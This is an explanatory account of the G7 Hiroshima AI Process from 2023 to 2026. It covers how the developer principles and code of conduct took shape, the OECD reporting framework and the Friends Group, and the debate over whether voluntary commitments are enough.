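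The ministers also proposed projects on disinformation with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, such as research on how to recognize false or misleading material made with AI, including material from foreign governments or groups trying to manipulate opinion. They welcomed a "Global Challenge on Trust in the Age of Generative AI", which was to launch later that year.

Little of this was finished on 7 September. The OECD report was complete, and the ministers had agreed on a list of risks and opportunities. They also said they "commit" to developing principles and a code of conduct for developers and presenting them to the leaders for discussion. The ten items were only things that the principles "could include". The ministers would "aim" to complete a comprehensive policy framework by the end of the year, with principles for everyone involved in AI, including users. They would "plan" to promote the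 disinformation projects, with no budget or list of participants.

The Japanese summary does not follow these distinctions closely. It presents the ten items as the agreed outline of the principles and says the G7 will complete the principles for all AI actors within the year. However, its wording on the developer principles and code is more cautious than that of the English statement, and describes their presentation to the leaders as an aim.

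### The report to the council and the reshuffle

The AI Strategy Council met the following day for 40 minutes. Matsumoto told its members that being able to list the items in some detail had been a significant achievement, according to the Cabinet Office's *第5回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). He thought work on the principles and code would help make national systems interoperable. He also reported a shared view that the G7 should stay united and reach a conclusion, so that countries with common values could lead and then bring in others.

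The experts welcomed the result, particularly the promise to consult people outside government, but one asked who would monitor whether developers followed a code of conduct. The member pointed out that negotiators at the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with its own draft AI treaty, were discussing whether each country would need an independent supervisory body. Another member said the debate might move on to what governments should do when companies failed to meet their responsibilities. The ministers' statement did not address either question.

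Murai said that the G7, despite having little time, had agreed the outline on the basis of a Japanese proposal that the council had discussed in August. The government withheld the proposal, so it is not possible to tell how much of the outline's wording came from Japan. The United States may also have influenced the wording. Takaichi had told the August meeting that Washington was seeking voluntary commitments on safety, security and trust from leading AI companies. Murai did not say who had written the Japanese proposal, but his account suggests that several parts of the government worked on it.

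On 13 September, six days after the ministers' meeting, Kishida reshuffled the cabinet and Junji Suzuki replaced Matsumoto. The G7 had not yet agreed on the final principles or the code of conduct, and the Kyoto meeting on Matsumoto's schedule was less than four weeks away.

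## The handover to later ministers (September 2023 to 2026)

Junji Suzuki was minister for 92 days, from 13 September to 14 December 2023. During that time the G7 finished its principles, adopted a code of conduct and prepared to pass the process to Italy, which held the next presidency.

Kishida was also active in the talks, and in October he told a United Nations conference in Kyoto that elaborate false images and information could cause social disorder. On 30 October the G7 leaders issued a joint statement with the developer principles and the code of conduct attached (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, *G7 Leaders' Statement on the Hiroshima AI Process*, 2023). In it, they told ministers to complete the comprehensive policy framework and a work plan for continuing the process by the end of the year.

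### From the September outline to the final principles

The governments kept all ten items in the G7 (2023) outline of 7 September, in the same order, and added an eleventh. The table compares the outline with the final text, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*.

| | September outline | Final text, 30 October |
|---|---|---|
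| 1 | Take safety measures and consider risks to society before release | Identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout development and use |
| 2 | "Endeavor" to find and reduce vulnerabilities after release | Drops "endeavor"; adds incidents and patterns of misuse |
| 3 | Publish capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | Almost the same; adds accountability as a purpose |
| 4 | Share information responsibly | Adds the reporting of incidents |
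| 5 | Draw up and disclose plans for managing risk | Adds that developers should carry the policies out |
| 6 | Invest in security against cyberattacks and insiders | Adds physical security and covers the whole life cycle |
| 7 | Use watermarks or similar techniques | Adds records of where content came from, but only "where technically feasible" |
| 8 | Give priority to research on social, environmental and safety risks | Replaces environmental risks with security risks |
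| 9 | Give priority to systems that address major world problems | Almost unchanged |
| 10 | Help develop technical standards and align with them | Asks developers to adopt standards only "where appropriate" |
| 11 | No such principle | Manage the data that goes into a system, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

Some of the new wording is firmer. In September, a developer could have satisfied the fifth item by writing and publishing a risk policy, but under the final text it should also follow the policy. The wording on watermarks and technical standards is weaker, because a developer can argue that a technique is not feasible or that a standard is not appropriate.

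Most of the added detail is in explanatory notes. Under the first principle, developers should now combine their own tests with independent outside ones, using methods such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or behave harmfully. Under the third, they should publish a transparency report for every significant new release.

In the introduction to the principles, the G7 also said that nobody should build or release systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights, and called such systems "not acceptable". It did not say who would decide whether a system fell into this category.

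The eleventh principle filled the gap that ministers had left on copyright and personal data, though only in general terms. Under the notes, developers should manage data quality to reduce harmful bias, support "appropriate transparency" about training data, and comply with applicable laws. Japan could therefore keep its broad copyright exception for AI training, while other members could apply stricter rules.

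The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is based on the principles and sets out 11 actions on the same subjects. The governments seem to have finished the principles first, since the principles refer to the code as still to come, even though the leaders issued both on the same day.

Neither document contains penalties, but the governments promised to work with the OECD, GPAI and others on proposals for monitoring tools. This partly answered the member of Japan's AI Strategy Council who had asked in September who would check whether developers followed a code.

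### The December framework and the talks with Italy

Suzuki chaired the AI part of an online ministers' meeting on 1 December, while Kono chaired the part on data flows, according to MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers’ Meeting* (2023). The ministers endorsed the comprehensive policy framework, which has four parts:

- the OECD's report on generative AI
- the guiding principles, for developers and for all AI actors
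- the code of conduct
- project-based cooperation

In the G7 (2023) statement, the ministers introduced principles for all AI actors. They extended the 11 developer principles, where relevant, to everyone who designs, provides or uses advanced AI systems. They also added a twelfth, on responsible use, which says that people and organizations should look for ways to improve digital literacy and should share information about new risks. A company that buys a chatbot, for example, should look for opportunities to teach its staff how such systems can spread disinformation. The ministers specified that the principles also apply to users of open-source systems.

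The projects included the Global Challenge against disinformation that the ministers had welcomed in September. According to the Japanese text of G7 (2023), the projects should also help to evaluate technologies for verifying where content came from and for labelling content that AI has produced.

In their December work plan, the ministers planned to seek support from more governments in 2024, encourage developers to commit to the code and propose ways of monitoring them. They also planned a website listing the organizations that had committed. The outreach to governments led to the Friends Group, and the monitoring proposal led to the OECD's reporting framework.

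The ministers called their work the "first successful international framework" to combine guiding principles with a code of conduct for advanced AI. The leaders approved it on 6 December. Asia News Network's *G7 agrees on AI-related guidelines at ministerial meeting* (2023), a Yomiuri Shimbun article, attributes the agreement to a shared sense of urgency about false information, despite the members' different positions on regulation. It also reports that Kishida had asked Hideki Murai, by then a deputy chief cabinet secretary, to coordinate the ministries.

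Suzuki's last recorded step in the process was a meeting on 11 December with Adolfo Urso, the Italian minister for enterprise. They confirmed that the G7 would continue the process under Italy on the basis of the work plan, according to MIC's *Outcomes of Bilateral Meeting between Mr. Suzuki Junji, Minister for Internal Affairs* (2023). Three days later Matsumoto returned to the ministry.

### Matsumoto's second term

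By the time Matsumoto returned, the G7 had settled the texts, and the remaining work was to get governments and companies to use them. In *2024 MIC Minister’s New Year’s Greeting*, Matsumoto (2024) described the framework as the first international one on generative AI. He expected spreading its results to promote cooperation on reliable AI and help maintain a free and open internet.

His greeting a year earlier had barely mentioned AI. This time he included the Hiroshima AI Process among the ministry's international achievements, but he gave it only two sentences and did not mention monitoring or the Italian presidency.

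Italy made adoption of the code one of its priorities. At a two-day meeting in Verona and Trento that ended on 15 March 2024, G7 ministers said they "remain committed" to advancing the process (Arab News, 2024) and agreed to develop ways of monitoring organizations that chose to follow the code. The G7's digital working group then asked the OECD to design a method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024), and the leaders supported the plan at their June summit in Apulia.

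The OECD tested a questionnaire with 20 organizations from 10 countries between 19 July and 6 September, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a history by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US non-profit. The G7 made these decisions jointly and left the design to officials and the OECD, so they are not evidence of what Matsumoto himself proposed.

Kishida, rather than Matsumoto, launched the Friends Group at the OECD's ministerial council meeting in May 2024. Its members are governments that support the "spirit" of the process and take part voluntarily. They exchange information about their AI policies and meet companies and academics. MIC slides from March 2025 date the launch to May 2023, but this must be an error, because the leaders only ordered the process that month.

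Within Japan, MIC and METI issued the first version of their AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024. The guidelines replaced separate guidance from the two ministries and incorporated the Hiroshima principles, but remained voluntary. They followed a plan that Takamura of MIC had described to the ministry's experts in June 2023. Under that plan, the OECD was also expected to revise its principles, and it did so in 2024 (Cupać, 2025, *The Gender Code*). Matsumoto headed MIC when the guidelines were issued, but the plan came from officials and predated his second term.

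### The reporting framework under Murakami

Seiichiro Murakami succeeded Matsumoto on 1 October 2024. Two weeks later, G7 digital ministers met in Cernobbio, Italy, to discuss the results of the trial, and in December the members agreed on the final questionnaire. The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025, at an event alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris.

Participating organizations answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and label AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers in full. Participants should answer every question and update their reports once a year, according to MIC slides from December 2025. They must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI or has endorsed the OECD's AI principles.

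The first 19 reports appeared on 22 April 2025, as the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* confirms. CAIDP counts 17, because it leaves out two small organizations, MGOIT of Romania and West Lake of the United States. The first group included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and seven Japanese companies: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. Six more organizations, including Amazon and Hitachi, reported later that year, bringing the total to 25.

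MIC also hosted the first in-person meeting of the Friends Group, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. About 40 countries and regions sent representatives. Yoichi Iida, the official who had briefed other ministries on the G7 talks in 2023, chaired the meeting. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba sent a video message, and a junior MIC minister, Adachi, spoke at the reception about promoting international rule-making, according to MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*. MIC's summaries do not mention Murakami among the participants.

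At the meeting, Japan announced a Partners' Community for companies and other organizations that support the Friends Group. It had 16 founding members and imposed no obligations on them. By 29 October 2025, it had 26 members and the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region, according to MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025).

Meanwhile, governments were paying more attention to the economic benefits of AI. In its December 2025 slides, MIC described an impression that the focus at the Paris summit had moved from safety to opportunity. In June 2025, under Canada's presidency, the G7 leaders concentrated on helping public services and small firms adopt AI, and treated the Hiroshima process as a way to build trust in AI.

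### Hayashi, Fujii and the position in late 2026

Yoshimasa Hayashi became minister on 21 October 2025. At a meeting in Montreal that December, G7 ministers expressed interest in wider use of the reporting framework and asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

Matsumoto left the House of Representatives on 23 January 2026, after more than 25 years as a member. He died in Tokyo on 27 July, aged 67, from complications of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerve cells that control movement.

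The Friends Group met again in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026. By then it had 66 member countries and regions, and the Partners' Community had 38 organizations. Of the 66 members, 34 attended, and nine countries sent ministers, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026). Hayashi spoke at the opening, and a deputy read a message from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, who had been MIC minister in 2016.

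The meeting produced a one-year action plan that lists voluntary projects and the members or partners that will lead them (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). Most are workshops, training courses and exchanges of information. In the one project that deals directly with interoperability, Japan and Singapore plan to compare the code of conduct with guidance from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations to find where the two correspond. The comparison would not require a regulator to accept another country's test.

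On 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, the OECD launched a second version of the reporting framework. The questionnaire is simpler for small firms, and its questions differ depending on whether a company builds models, develops applications or uses other people's systems. It also covers agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. More than 50 organizations had promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026).

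Hisayuki Fujii replaced Hayashi on 17 September, and the OECD published 31 new reports on 2 October. Organizations had probably prepared most of them before Fujii took office, since the OECD had asked for reports by 1 September. The OECD had published four more by 19 November, bringing the total for 2026 to 35.

Judging by the OECD list, about 16 of the 35 reports came from organizations that had also reported in 2025, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 19 came from newcomers, ten of them French, including the Paris transport operator RATP and small software firms. The best-known model developer among the newcomers was Cohere, of Canada. The list therefore shows wider participation among companies that use AI, but only a small increase among those that build the most capable models.

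By 19 November, only about 20 of the organizations that the OECD had named in May had published their promised 2026 reports. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among the many that had not. The framework is voluntary, so they faced no penalty for missing the OECD's date.

### Is a voluntary code enough?

CAIDP, a member of the Partners' Community, welcomed the first company reports in June 2025 as a step towards accountability, but told the G7 leaders in the same statement that voluntary commitments "will not provide the legal clarity needed to protect human rights". It asked for enforceable laws based on the Hiroshima principles, a ban on AI that violates human rights and a duty to shut down systems that evade human control. Cupać likewise finds that the main international AI texts lack strong enforcement. She also notes that neither the Hiroshima principles nor the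 code mentions gender, although AI hiring tools and facial recognition have disadvantaged women.

Speed is the best-supported argument for the voluntary approach. The G7 issued its principles and code just over five months after the leaders ordered the talks. The Council of Europe, by contrast, adopted its binding AI treaty in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. By December 2025, 16 countries, including Japan, and the European Union had signed, but the treaty could take effect only after five countries ratified it. A binding G7 text would also have reopened the members' dispute over legislation.

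The G7 presented the principles as guidance for organizations to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. On that reading, CAIDP's demand for legislation is compatible with the code, and the disagreement is over how long governments can reasonably rely on it.

The Friends Group has many members outside the G7, including India, Kenya and Indonesia, but about half of its members did not attend the March 2026 meeting, which weakens the case for its breadth. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important talks on AI governance.

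China was not among the 59 members that MIC listed in November 2025. However, it co-sponsored a United Nations resolution on safe and trustworthy AI with 122 other countries in March 2024, according to *AI Diplomacy* by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Masaaki Taira, a former Japanese digital minister, warned in *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (June 2026) that innovation and safety would be hard to balance without global rules that include China.

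By 19 November 2026, neither Meta, xAI, Mistral AI nor any Chinese developer had published a report. The OECD can only invite companies to report, whereas a regulator could require reports from every company that sells in its market.

The reports make it easier for outsiders to compare what companies say about their safety work, but they are weak evidence that the code has changed that work. Supporters can cite the OECD's September 2025 finding that many participating organizations were developing more sophisticated ways of evaluating their systems, reported in Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). Participants have also described benefits within their own organizations, as MIC's *Reporting Framework* records. But the OECD does not check the answers before it publishes them, and it states that taking part does not certify compliance with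 the code. Its analysis also covers only organizations that volunteered, some of which might have adopted the same practices anyway.
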